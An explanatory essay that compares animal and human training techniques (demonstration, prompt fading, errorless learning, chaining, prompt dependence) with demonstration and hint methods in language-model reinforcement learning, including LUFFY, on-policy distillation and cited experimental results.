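Dogs don't necessarily copy the movement they are shown. According to ELTE Department of Ethology's *Dogs try to make sense of what we expect from them*, dogs that could see the goal of an action tended to reach it in their own way, and they imitated the body movement when there was no obvious goal. Demonstration therefore works well for teaching a dog to open a door, but less well for teaching it to use a particular paw. Dogs also have trouble copying the exact order of a sequence that has no clear goal. One study found no evidence that they could copy unusual body movements they were unlikely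 to have made before.

### Copying compared with shaping

Fugazza and Miklósi first compared "Do as I do" with shaping in 2014, measuring how long owners took to get one correct performance. Fugazza summarized the results on the blog Do You Believe in Dog? (2014). Copying was faster for complex tasks, such as closing a drawer or opening a locker and taking out an object. For simple tasks, such as knocking over a bottle or ringing a bell, the difference was not significant. A dog is likely to knock over a bottle by chance while exploring it, so a trainer using shaping soon has something to reward.

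In *Social learning in dog training*, Fugazza and Miklósi (2015) then set a harder test for 38 dogs and their owners. Each owner had 30 minutes to get the dog to perform a new action five times in a row. The two actions were sliding open a cabinet door and jumping so that at least the front paws left the ground. Owners who succeeded with their second action had ten minutes to teach the dog to do it in response to a word. The next day, they said the word while standing still with their eyes closed, first in a new place and then where they had trained.

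| Test | "Do as I do" | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the door five times in a row | 19 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Jumped five times in a row | 14 of 20 | 7 of 18 |
| Responded to the word the next day, new place | 11 of 14 | 1 of 11 |
| Responded to the word the next day, same place | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 |

The differences were statistically significant for opening the door and for responding in a new place, but not for the other two tests. Among the dogs that succeeded, those that copied also reached five performances significantly sooner, for both actions. The timing rules, if anything, favored shaping, because timing started only at the first click for shaping but before the first demonstration for copying.

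The result in the new place is the most striking, although it comes from only 25 dogs. It also leaves out two dogs that had copied the jump but did not learn to jump on a spoken cue within the ten minutes. Counting them as failures gives 11 of 16, still far better than 1 of 11. Fugazza and Miklósi suggest that the sight of the owner jumping may have set off a jump in these two dogs. That would make them cases of prompt dependence, since they jumped only with the owner's demonstration.

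The comparison has other weaknesses. Fugazza and Miklósi did not assign the methods at random. The owners who used "Do as I do" had already passed an exam in it with their dogs, and those who used shaping were professional trainers who worked that way. The results therefore apply to dogs that already know how to copy, and the 30 minutes do not include the time spent teaching them to do so. Fugazza also introduced "Do as I do" to dog training and wrote a book about it, so a replication by other researchers would be valuable.

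The shaping group also had to work without lures or cues, which trainers can use in everyday practice. A treat held above the dog's nose might have produced a first jump within seconds. The two studies give fairly good evidence that a demonstration helps a dog learn a complex task with an object, if the dog can already copy. They did not compare demonstration with luring or targeting, so they don't show which a trainer should try first.

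## Should a language model copy demonstrations?

Written examples can teach a language model a behavior it has never produced. A modest number of examples that show a useful way of working can prepare the model for reinforcement learning. However, training models to copy other people's full solutions to the hardest problems has often made them worse.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes a model's probabilities directly, so the model can learn from them even though it writes nothing during training. Thorndike's cats, by contrast, learned little when he moved their paws for them.

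### How copying reaches an answer the model never sampled

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a question together with a finished example answer. At each position in the answer, it assigns probabilities to all the tokens that could come next, given the question and the part of the example before that point. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the example's actual next token more probable. If x is the question, y* the example answer and π the model's probability for a token, the loss to minimize is

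−Σ_t log π(y*_t | x, y*_{<t})

The reinforcement loss looks much the same. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form that, without hints or penalties, comes to

−(1/G) Σ_i A_i Σ_t log π(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

Here y_i is one of the model's own G rollouts and A_i is its advantage. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of text the model has just written, depending on how well the text scored. Fine-tuning always raises the probability of text from another source, as if the example were a rollout with an advantage of 1.

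Fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches rare behavior much faster than reinforcement does. In the simplified model used earlier, reinforcement raises the score of a correct answer that has probability p at the rate p(1 − p). Fine-tuning raises it at the rate 1 − p, because the model doesn't have to sample the answer first. For an answer with a probability of 0.001, the rates are about 0.001 for reinforcement and 0.999 for fine-tuning, which is a thousand times as fast.

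Fine-tuning on a demonstration can help even if the model remains very unlikely to reproduce it exactly. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.5, its chance of writing the whole solution is about 1 in 10^301. If fine-tuning raises every probability to 0.9, the chance is still only about 1 in 10^46. But the model becomes more likely to make similar choices in its own solutions, such as checking a sum before going on, and some of those solutions may be correct.

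### Examples first, reinforcement afterwards

Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples and then use reinforcement learning. Lambert traces this order to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned InstructGPT on about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict which answers people preferred, and used those predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning.

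Later recipes used far more examples and took most of them from other models. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, starts with about a million examples. It then trains on about a million comparisons between answers, and ends with reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 problems with checkable answers.

Training can alternate between demonstrations and reinforcement learning, with each trained model supplying demonstrations for the next stage. For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), the developers heavily filtered more than 100,000 worked solutions from an earlier model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a new model on the remaining solutions, then gave it a long period of reinforcement learning. Next, they collected about 800,000 more examples, largely from the trained model's own best answers, for another round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

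According to Lambert, a popular recipe by November 2026 was to fine-tune one general model, train several specialists from it and then combine their skills in a single student. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. The last step uses on-policy distillation, in which the specialists score the student's own attempts. Laboratories' methods still differ widely. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

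### Teaching a way of working

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why the same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

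Qwen already tended to check its results (verification) and abandon approaches that weren't working (backtracking), but Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions that showed these habits. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions in five passes, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original result.

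Longer answers alone did not explain the improvement. One control used examples with no reasoning, and another used examples with meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning. Llama finished at about 30% to 35% with either set, roughly the same as without any examples. The examples with no reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped trying out the useful habits.

In another set of examples, every solution showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well with these examples as with correct ones. It could learn from the later reward which answers were right, as long as the examples had made it search in a useful way. The copying dogs did nearly the reverse, since they tended to adopt the goal rather than the method.

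Some of the examples also showed two other habits, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. A developer may therefore not need to know in advance which habit will help most.

Because these examples all came from Countdown, the team ran a second test with general mathematical text. They selected web pages that showed the habits, had a model rewrite them as worked questions, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama again caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning. The same amount of mathematical text without the habits helped little.

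Both tests used small models and measured success on a single game. Llama reached about 30% without any examples, so the experiment shows how demonstrations can help a model past a plateau but is weaker evidence about tasks where every rollout fails.

### Putting a demonstration among the rollouts

A developer can also add demonstrations during reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which groups seven of the model's own rollouts with one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. Even if all seven rollouts fail, the group contains a success, so the model gets an update.

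LUFFY subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. When all seven of the model's attempts fail, the demonstration has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. When six succeed, the demonstration's advantage falls to 0.125, and when all seven succeed, the demonstration has no effect. The model therefore copies most on the problems it can't solve, and the developer doesn't have to set a schedule.

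An early version learned quickly but soon leveled off at about the same performance as ordinary reinforcement learning. It weighted each demonstrated token by the model's current probability for it, which brought back the slow rate p(1 − p). The model mostly learned tokens it already found likely and neglected the unfamiliar ones that could have taught it something new. Yan and colleagues replaced the weight p with p/(p + 0.1), which changes the rate to

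0.1 × p(1 − p) / (p + 0.1)²

The rate for a token with a 1% probability rises from about 0.01 to 0.08, slightly above the new rate for a token with a 50% probability.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems and compared the methods on six mathematics tests and three tests of other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics, average | Other subjects, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
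| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The usual two-stage order beat reinforcement learning alone in mathematics but did much worse in other subjects. LUFFY avoided that drop and used 59% of the computing time of the two-stage method. On problems too hard for Llama-3.1-8B, reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

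A later test was much less favorable. In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang and colleagues list LUFFY at 5.2 points below the untrained model in mathematics. They took this figure from Liao and colleagues, so the two papers report a single experiment. It used 15,000 training problems and three models, with these average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | LUFFY | GRPO |
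|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8 | 41.5 | 60.6 | 68.7 |

Fine-tuning made all three models worse, and LUFFY made two of them worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 25 points with LUFFY on two tests outside mathematics. Yan and colleagues had found LUFFY 5.5 points better than ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but here its advantage on the same model was only 0.6 points.

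Liao and colleagues blame a mismatch between DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the models' own ways of answering. Qwen3's reward fell very low at the start of training, and the length of Llama's answers swung widely. Qwen3 already had an effective style from extensive reinforcement learning, so copying another style could make it worse, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B had started at only 19 points. A strong starting point can't be the whole explanation, because Llama started weak and still got worse. The limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer may also have hurt models that picked up DeepSeek-R1's long style, since an answer that is cut off receives no reward.

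Both teams had an interest in the outcome, since Yan's group was testing its own method and Liao's group was using LUFFY as a baseline for a rival one. Liao's group ran the published code and matched only the batch size and the number of training steps, so different settings might have suited their models better. LUFFY seems to help some models a good deal, but a developer can't assume that it will work better than training without demonstrations.

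### When people wrote the solutions

Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human-written solutions to their hard problems. With the full solutions, its success rate on these problems rose from 0.57% to 2.0%, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The copying also damaged skills the model already had, lowering its success rate on AIME 2025 from 48% to 34%.

In a second version, each example began with the opening of the human solution and continued with a correct ending that the model had written itself. The success rate on the hard problems was 5.1%, and the AIME result was 38%. The model's own writing seems to have limited the damage, but this version still did worse than training without demonstrations. (The paper is inconsistent about these two models, describing them in one place as only fine-tuned and in another as fine-tuned and then reinforced.)

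Changing how long the model trained did not fix the problem. Over several passes, the model fit the human solutions closely, but it memorized them and its answers became less varied. When training stopped earlier, the model could not write reliably in either its old style or the new one.

A loss of variety is especially harmful for group-relative training. With a 1% success rate and eight independent attempts at each problem, about 8% of groups contain both successes and failures. If the model instead repeats one approach to each problem, all eight attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so almost no group would produce an update, even if the average success rate were still 1%. When Qu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after the second kind of fine-tuning, the model's variety stayed low, and it solved virtually no more of the hard problems than ordinary reinforcement learning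 did.

They also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but could not get it to train stably. Their own method puts the openings of the solutions in the input as hints, so the model never has to copy them.

These results fit the Countdown experiment better than they first appear to. Published solutions usually leave out false starts and checks, while models such as Qwen3 solve problems through long stretches of trial and correction. Llama learned these habits from its examples, but Qwen3 may have lost them by copying polished solutions.

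### Letting a teacher score the student's own attempts

Copying has another weakness, which grows with the length of the answer. A demonstration shows the model how to continue from a good beginning, but at test time the model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If it goes wrong at one token in 10,000 and never recovers, an answer of 1,000 tokens will have an average of about 48 tokens off course, and an answer of 2,000 tokens will have about 187, almost four times as many. If the model corrected each mistake immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

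In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and a stronger model, the teacher, scores each token, so the student can learn what to do after its own mistakes. Lambert warns that the theory behind this argument comes from older work on imitation and is only an analogy for language models, although the method has worked well in practice.

A common version gives each token an advantage of

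A_t = log π_teacher(a_t | s_t) − log π_student(a_t | s_t)

where a_t is the token the student wrote and s_t is the question plus everything the student had written before it. Suppose the student gave a token a 20% probability. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the advantage is about 1.1 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher would have given it 2%, the advantage is about −2.3.

These scores don't depend on whether the final answer is right, so the student can learn from a group of rollouts that all fail. This partly gets around the zero-reward barrier, but the scores apply only to situations the student reaches. If the student never begins a promising approach, the teacher can discourage what it does instead but can't show it how the better approach continues. The star-graph experiments are also a reason for caution, since a different kind of step score from stronger models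 did not help the student.

The method also needs a teacher whose probabilities the developer can read, and usually one that divides text into the same tokens as the student. Human-written solutions don't provide such probabilities. Some other training must first produce a capable teacher. In the recipes with several specialists, that training is mostly reinforcement learning in each specialist's field.

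One variant, self-distillation, uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher copy sees extra information, such as a correct attempt at the problem, and the student copy learns to give similar probabilities without it. In the practice code that accompanies Lambert's book, the correct attempt comes from the student's own group of rollouts. The program skips any problem on which they all fail, so, like GRPO, it learns nothing from those problems. Cursor used hints as the extra information when training its coding model, Composer 2.5. A judge model looked for common bugs in the rollouts and inserted a hint where it found one, so the student could learn from the correction without a stronger teacher.

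Several leading developers now use on-policy distillation, which suggests that it is good at combining skills. But their training recipes change many things at once, so they are weak evidence that the method can teach a behavior the student never attempts.

### Choosing the demonstrations

Demonstrations are a good way to teach a model a general habit it lacks, such as checking its work. If the model already has good habits but fails because particular problems are very hard, copying solutions to those problems is more likely to do harm. In either case, the developer should also run reinforcement learning without demonstrations for comparison, since it worked better in Qu's experiments and for two of Liao's three models.

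A thousand examples were enough to introduce backtracking in Countdown. Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 used much larger sets because they had to prepare a model for many kinds of request. A thousand is a reasonable starting point for teaching one habit in one kind of task, but nobody has shown it to be the minimum, since none of these experiments varied only the number of examples.

Examples should probably be close to the model's own style, especially if it already performs well. The best source may be the model itself or an earlier version of it, as with DeepSeek-R1, if the developer can collect rare attempts that show the desired behavior. Examples from a different model can also help. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1 greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude's examples worked well for Llama. But both the Qwen and Llama models were base models, which had not yet learned to answer as assistants, so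 they may have had fewer skills that copying could damage.

The fine-tuning loss before any training roughly measures how close an example is to what the model would already write. An average loss of 0.7 per token means that the model typically gives the example's tokens a probability of about 50%, while a loss of 2.3 means about 10%. If two examples show the same habit, training on the one with the lower loss should disturb the model less. But the model learns little from an example with almost no loss, so the unfamiliar tokens should be the ones that show the new habit.

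Demonstrations should show the working, including mistakes and how to recover from them. Whether their final answers are correct matters less if reinforcement learning with a reliable checker comes next. If fine-tuning is the last stage, the final answers should be correct, because no later training will fix them.

A developer can decide when to stop fine-tuning by saving the model after each pass through the examples and sampling several attempts at each of a set of new problems. This is better than watching the loss, which keeps falling while the model memorizes the examples. The developer can stop once the new habit appears regularly, some problems have both successful and failed attempts, and the attempts at a given problem still differ from one another. The developer should also test older skills along the way, to catch a drop like the one on AIME. If the attempts become repetitive or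 older skills decline before the habit appears, changing the length of training probably won't help, and the developer should look for examples closer to how the model already solves problems.

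## How do trainers withdraw help without losing the behavior?

Trainers withdraw help in small steps, or give it later and later, while they keep rewarding the behavior. They want the learner to respond to a signal that will still be there when the help is gone. Experiments with pigeons in the 1960s established the main principles, but most comparisons of practical methods come from teaching programs for children, especially children with autism, rather than from animal training.

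When a dog follows a treat into a sit, the treat controls the behavior, but the owner wants the word "sit" to control it. *Prompt and Prompt-Fading Procedures* (Schnell, Cengher and Kisamore, 2023) describes fading as transferring stimulus control from the prompt to the signal that should naturally govern the behavior. The owner might make the same hand movement without a treat, then make it smaller, and then say the word just before moving the hand. The owner still rewards each sit with food, but now takes it from a pocket.

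If the owner removes the treat and the gesture all at once, the dog probably won't sit, because it has had no reason to notice the word. The owner then has nothing to reward. If the owner keeps helping for too long, the dog gets food for following a hand, whether or not it notices the word.

### Pigeons that made almost no errors

In 1963, the psychologist Herbert Terrace asked whether an animal has to make mistakes to learn a discrimination, which means responding to one signal and not another. His pigeons could earn food by pecking a key when it was red but not when it was green, so a peck at the green key was an error.

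In the usual procedure, a pigeon first learns to peck steadily at the red key. The green light then appears at full brightness and for as long as the red one. The pigeon pecks at it too, and stops only gradually as those pecks go unrewarded.

Terrace introduced the unrewarded key soon after the pigeons had started pecking, and at first he made it very different from the red one. In one version, the red key stayed lit for five seconds, while the unrewarded key was at first presented dark for half a second. A pigeon is unlikely to peck a dark key, especially one it sees so briefly. Terrace then made the unrewarded key brighter and left it on for longer, until it was fully green for five seconds and differed from the red key only in color.

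Over 28 sessions, pigeons trained in the usual way averaged more than 3,000 errors, while those introduced to the green key early and gradually averaged about 25. Other pigeons met the green key early but at full strength, or gradually but only after long training with red. They also made errors, so the method needed both the early start and the gradual change.

The extra differences in brightness and duration were a prompt, which Terrace faded. The prompt was unusual because the correct response to the green key was not to peck. He began with a key that the pigeons already ignored and changed it too slowly for them to start pecking.

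In a second experiment that year, Terrace moved control from color to the angle of a line. Pigeons that already discriminated red from green had to peck at a vertical line and not at a horizontal one. He projected the vertical line onto the red key and the horizontal line onto the green key, and slowly dimmed the colors until only the lines remained. These pigeons learned without errors. Other pigeons made errors when they went straight from colors to lines, or when they saw the lines on the colored keys for a while before the colors suddenly disappeared. The old signal therefore had to fade gradually to prevent errors, because showing it together with the new one was not enough.

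Dog trainers could use the same approach for scent work. *Calibrating canines* (2024) proposes starting detection dogs on a standard odor whose concentration the trainer can control. The trainer would make the target odor strong at first and introduce other odors gradually, so that the dog rarely responded to the wrong one. Trainers can't easily do this with some substances that dogs have to find, such as TNT, which may give off so little odor that a new dog hardly notices it. Once a dog had learned the task with the standard odor, the trainer could use fading to move it to the harder one.

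### Giving the help later

When a trainer fades a prompt by making it weaker, it is hard to tell when control has passed from the prompt to the intended cue. As long as some red remains behind the line, a correct peck may depend on the color or the line. Touchette (1971) solved this problem by keeping the prompt's strength constant and changing its timing.

Touchette worked with young people who had severe intellectual disabilities. They first learned to press a red key instead of a white one. He then put a different shape on each key, with the red light behind the correct shape. The red light came on half a second later on the next trial after each correct response, and half a second sooner after an error.

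A learner could wait for the red light to indicate the correct key or choose by the shape right away. Those who learned the shapes eventually began to press the correct key before the light came on. The light could not have guided these presses, so the first in a steady run of them showed when the shape had begun to control the choice. The learners made few errors in the process.

The delay also gives the learner a reason to stop relying on help. After ten correct responses in a row, the light comes five seconds late, so a learner who waits for it also waits longer for the reward. This incentive depends on the learner's impatience, because a learner who doesn't mind waiting can keep earning every reward with help.

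Teachers call this method time delay or prompt delay. *An Evaluation of Parent Preference for Prompting Procedures* (Halbur, Kodak and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an instructor who waits one second before helping and increases the wait to two seconds after several trials in which the learner doesn't answer before the help comes. It also describes an experiment by Cariveau and colleagues (2016) in which two people with autism learned all 24 new responses taught with gradually increasing delays.

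The dog's owner can use the method by saying "sit" and waiting a second before moving a hand. Once the dog regularly sits during that second, the owner no longer needs the hand movement.

### How much help to start with

Teachers often have several prompts, from a spoken reminder, to a gesture or demonstration, to moving the learner's hands. They can start with the strongest or the weakest, or use a single prompt and delay it.

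| Procedure | What the teacher does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Most-to-least | Starts with the strongest help and reduces it after successes | The behavior is new, or mistakes are dangerous or hard to undo |
| Least-to-most | Gives the instruction, waits, and adds stronger help only if the learner needs it | The learner can already do part of the task |
| Time delay | Waits longer and longer before giving one prompt | The learner reliably responds to that prompt |

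Fentress and Lerman (2012) used most-to-least prompting with four levels of help. According to Halbur and colleagues, the first trial paired an instruction with full physical guidance, and after each correct response the therapist gave less help on the next trial. If a child failed with less help, the therapist went back one level. A trainer who uses shaping similarly returns to an easier criterion, but here the child always has to perform the same behavior.

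Some learners don't need the strongest prompt, even at the start. In *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* (2026), experimenters taught 12 children to point with an index finger. For each child, they looked for the least intrusive prompt that produced a correct point on three trials in a row. Ten needed an adult to guide their hand, but two could begin by copying a demonstration. The experimenters looked for each child's prompt during the first teaching session because testing prompts beforehand could have started teaching the children to point.

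Libby and colleagues (2008) compared most-to-least and least-to-most prompting by teaching children with autism to build Lego structures. All the children learned with most-to-least prompting and made fewer errors with it, but three of them learned faster with least-to-most.

Most-to-least prompting can hold a learner back because it gives help whether or not the learner needs it. Suppose a teacher is teaching a child to build a structure, using four levels of help and requiring three correct responses at each. A child who could already build it alone would have to complete 12 trials with help first. With least-to-most prompting, the same child could build it alone on the first trial, but a child who can't yet build it will begin many trials by making a mistake or waiting for help.

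In a second experiment, Libby and colleagues added a short delay to most-to-least prompting, so the child could begin alone before the teacher helped. The children learned nearly as fast as with least-to-most prompting and still made fewer errors. This combination is a sensible default when a teacher doesn't know how much help a learner needs.

Other comparisons have produced mixed results. Seaver and Bourret (2014) identified the type of prompt that suited each of their participants with autism, then compared ways of fading it. According to Halbur and colleagues, least-to-most prompting was fastest for three participants and time delay for four. A 2018 review of such comparisons by Cengher and colleagues is one of several that support time delay. A teacher who plans to teach a learner many similar skills could therefore try two methods on the first few and keep the one that works better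 for that learner.

Halbur and colleagues trained four parents of three children with disabilities to use all three methods, then let them choose. All four preferred least-to-most prompting, although their ratings before training had been different. Their preference is little evidence of which method teaches fastest, but a parent is more likely to keep using a method that feels manageable.

Many studies support prompting for people with autism. *Prompting* (Sam, 2024) cites a systematic review that counted 133 single-case studies and 7 group studies. Single-case studies track each learner closely before and during teaching. They can show convincingly that a method worked for those learners, but they usually involve only a few people. The results and the rankings of methods may not apply to dogs or horses, which can't follow spoken explanations and may react differently to physical guidance.

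### When help draws attention away

A prompt can produce the correct response on every trial and still teach the learner nothing about the cue it is meant to respond to. Suppose a teacher wants a child to tell b from d and points to the correct card each time. The child can follow the finger without looking at the letters. Even if the teacher makes the pointing less and less obvious, the child may just watch the finger more closely.

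The teacher could instead exaggerate the part of the letter that distinguishes it. The round part of the b might start out large and dark, on the right of a faint stem, and shrink to normal size over many trials. The child has to look at the relevant feature from the beginning. Behavior analysts call this a within-stimulus prompt, and a pointing finger an extra-stimulus prompt.

Schreibman (1975) compared two kinds of prompt for teaching six children with autism difficult discriminations between pictures and between sounds. The children usually failed to learn without a prompt, and always failed with an added prompt such as pointing. They usually succeeded when the prompt exaggerated the relevant part of the picture or sound.

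Koegel and Rincover (1976) showed how an added prompt can interfere with learning. They taught children to respond to a color, then used that color to guide them through a harder discrimination. As the color faded, children with autism tended to keep following it, becoming good at detecting faint differences in color without learning the discrimination it was supposed to teach. Children without autism had much less trouble.

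Terrace's pigeons, however, moved successfully from color to lines, even though color was also an added prompt. One difference is that many children with autism attend to only one part of a complex signal, so they may not notice a new signal while an old one still works. The pigeons also saw each line in the middle of the colored key they were about to peck, whereas a pointing finger draws the learner's eyes to a hand. An added prompt is therefore probably safer if the learner has to look at the relevant signal to use the prompt.

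More recent research on people also favors fading prompts within the relevant signal. *A Review of Prompt-Fading Procedures, Part II* (2020) examined studies that changed one component of a fading procedure at a time. It supports this approach, as well as letting learners go at their own pace and requiring an observing response, an action that shows the learner has attended to the signal. For example, a teacher might have a child trace the letter with a finger before choosing a card.

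The review also recommends starting with a conditional discrimination, where the correct choice depends on another signal, such as a spoken word. If a teacher says "apple" for ten trials in a row, the child can succeed by picking the same picture every time without listening to the word. If the teacher mixes "apple" with "banana" from the first trial, the child has to listen to choose correctly.

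A dog owner who says "sit" while moving a hand has a similar problem, because the dog can succeed by watching only the hand. If the owner says the word first, it is briefly the only cue the dog can use.

### Teaching a sequence from the end

When a behavior has several steps, a trainer can help by completing some of them for the learner. In backward chaining, the learner starts with the last step and the trainer sets up everything before it. Someone teaching a dog to put a toy in a box could proceed as follows:

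1. Give the dog the toy while its head is over the box, and reward it for letting go.
2. Give it the toy a metre away, and reward it for carrying the toy to the box and dropping it in.
3. Put the toy on the floor, and reward it for picking up the toy, carrying it and dropping it in.

The trainer helps the dog with the early steps of the sequence. Over time, the trainer helps with fewer of them, so the dog takes over earlier and each attempt still ends with steps it has already practiced. A hint that gives a language model the first part of a solution can work in much the same way.

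Forward chaining starts with the first step. The dog would earn food for picking up the toy, then for picking it up and carrying it, and finally for the whole sequence. *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment* (2026) describes a version of forward chaining in which two participants learned to build Lego structures one step at a time. They moved on to the next step after two correct, independent responses in a row. The experimenter blocked attempts at later steps, so the participants did not finish a structure until they reached its last step.

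Backward chaining has a theoretical advantage if the learner gets no help with the new step. Suppose a dog has practiced two steps and is learning a third. It performs each practiced step correctly 90% of the time and the new one 20% of the time, and it earns food only if all three are correct. Its chance of earning food is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%, wherever the new step comes in the sequence. But in forward chaining the new step comes last, so in about 65% of attempts the dog performs both practiced steps correctly, fails at the new one and gets nothing. This could weaken the practiced steps, as in the extinction waves that Tong and colleagues found in their simulated student.

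In backward chaining, the dog performs the new step before the steps it has already practiced. If the new step is picking up a toy and the dog fails, the trainer starts again before the dog reaches the practiced steps. The dog gets food when it picks up the toy and completes the practiced steps correctly.

Experiments with people have not shown a consistent advantage for backward chaining. Slocum and Tiger (2011) taught children with both forward and backward chaining and found them about equally efficient. In Walls, Zane and Ellis (1981), adults in vocational training made more errors when they attempted the whole task from the start than with either form of chaining. Teachers usually prompt the new step, so even an attempt that needs help ends in a reward. That may remove most of the disadvantage of forward chaining.

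The choice depends largely on the task. Backward chaining suits tasks with a satisfying result, because the learner finishes every time. A child who pulls up the last few centimetres of a zip, for example, ends up with a closed jacket. But the trainer has to be able to set up the situation just before the end. That is easy with a toy and a box but impossible with the landing of a horse's jump, which the horse can reach only by jumping.

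### When the learner keeps waiting for help

Prompt dependence is easy to create because helped responses usually earn the same reward as independent ones. If a child gets praise and a toy whether or not the teacher points, waiting for the teacher to point is the safer choice, and a child who waits has correctly learned that help always comes.

Trainers can prevent this by saving the best rewards for independent responses, for example by giving a large piece of food for an independent response and a small piece for a helped one. They should still reward helped responses while the behavior is new, or the learner may give up.

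Trainers can also treat dependence after it has developed. Gorgan and Kodak worked with three people with autism or another developmental disability who reliably did tasks such as laundry or cleaning the bathroom when prompted, but not on their own. According to *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior* (2024), they compared fading a spoken prompt, giving better rewards for independent responses, and allowing more time to respond. More time worked best for one person and better rewards for another. For the third, fading and more time worked equally well.

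An animal trainer may fail to fade a prompt because they don't realize they are giving it. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner unintentionally moved their head very slightly. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight.

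This is why the owners in Fugazza and Miklósi's tests stood still with their eyes closed. Other owners can run a similar test by giving the cue from behind a door or asking someone else to give it. If the dog no longer responds, it was not responding to the word alone.

### When the rewarded signal changes

Learning without errors can leave a learner unprepared for a change in the rules. In *Discrimination reversal following learning without “errors”*, Marsh and Johnson (1968) trained pigeons with Terrace's procedure and then reversed the rewards, so that only pecks at the previously unrewarded signal earned food. The pigeons stopped pecking at the signal that had earned food about as quickly as a control group did. But most of them never pecked at the other signal in five days of training, so they never found out that pecking it now earned food.

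The gradual training had created the problem that prompts are meant to solve, a response that never occurs. A pigeon trained in the usual way has pecked at both signals many times, and may try the unrewarded one again when pecking the other no longer earns a reward. But if the pigeon was trained without errors, it has hardly ever pecked at the unrewarded signal, so there is no response for a reward to strengthen.

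A later experiment, *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* (1976), found a smaller effect. Three pigeons learned to tell red from green in the usual way, and three learned with Terrace's gradual procedure, although one of these still made errors. After the reversal, the two groups came to respond to the newly rewarded color at about the same rate, except that one gradually trained pigeon needed much longer. The experiment shows that errorless training need not prevent a reversal, but with only six birds, it can't rule out a serious problem for some learners.

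Errors cause problems of their own. Terrace reported that pigeons trained in the usual way became agitated when they saw the unrewarded signal, while pigeons trained without errors stayed calm. Rilling (1977) later showed that such reactions can also follow errorless training, though they may be weaker. Mistakes are especially harmful for people with severe memory problems, who may repeat a wrong answer because they don't remember that it was wrong. Baddeley and Wilson (1994) found that people with amnesia learned better when the teaching kept them from guessing.

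A difficult reversal hardly matters for a detection dog whose target odor will stay the same for years. When the rewarded signal does change, the trainer can bring back a prompt to get the first response. A mealworm taped to the key got a reluctant starling to start pecking, and it might do the same for a pigeon that has learned to leave a green key alone.

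## How should hints be withdrawn in language model training?

Developers should have the model practice without hints throughout training, and remove each hint once the model succeeds without it. The evidence for practicing without hints is fairly good. There is much less evidence about how gradually to withdraw a hint, and one successful method never shortens its hints.

### How a hint produces an update

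A hint helps when it turns groups in which every rollout fails into mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. With eight rollouts per group, a hint that raises a model's success rate from 0.1% to 10% raises the share of mixed groups from under 1% to 57%. But if the hint raises the success rate to 99%, only 8% of groups are mixed, because most contain only successes.

Giving a model half of a solution can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing the first half of a solution, and the same chance of completing it from there, it needs about a million attempts to solve the problem alone. With the first half in its input, it needs about a thousand. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a simplified learner, in which a good hint cuts the number of attempts to roughly the square root of the number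 needed without it.

However, the update makes a successful answer more likely when the model sees the problem and the hint together. At test the model sees only the problem, so the improvement has to carry over to problems without hints.

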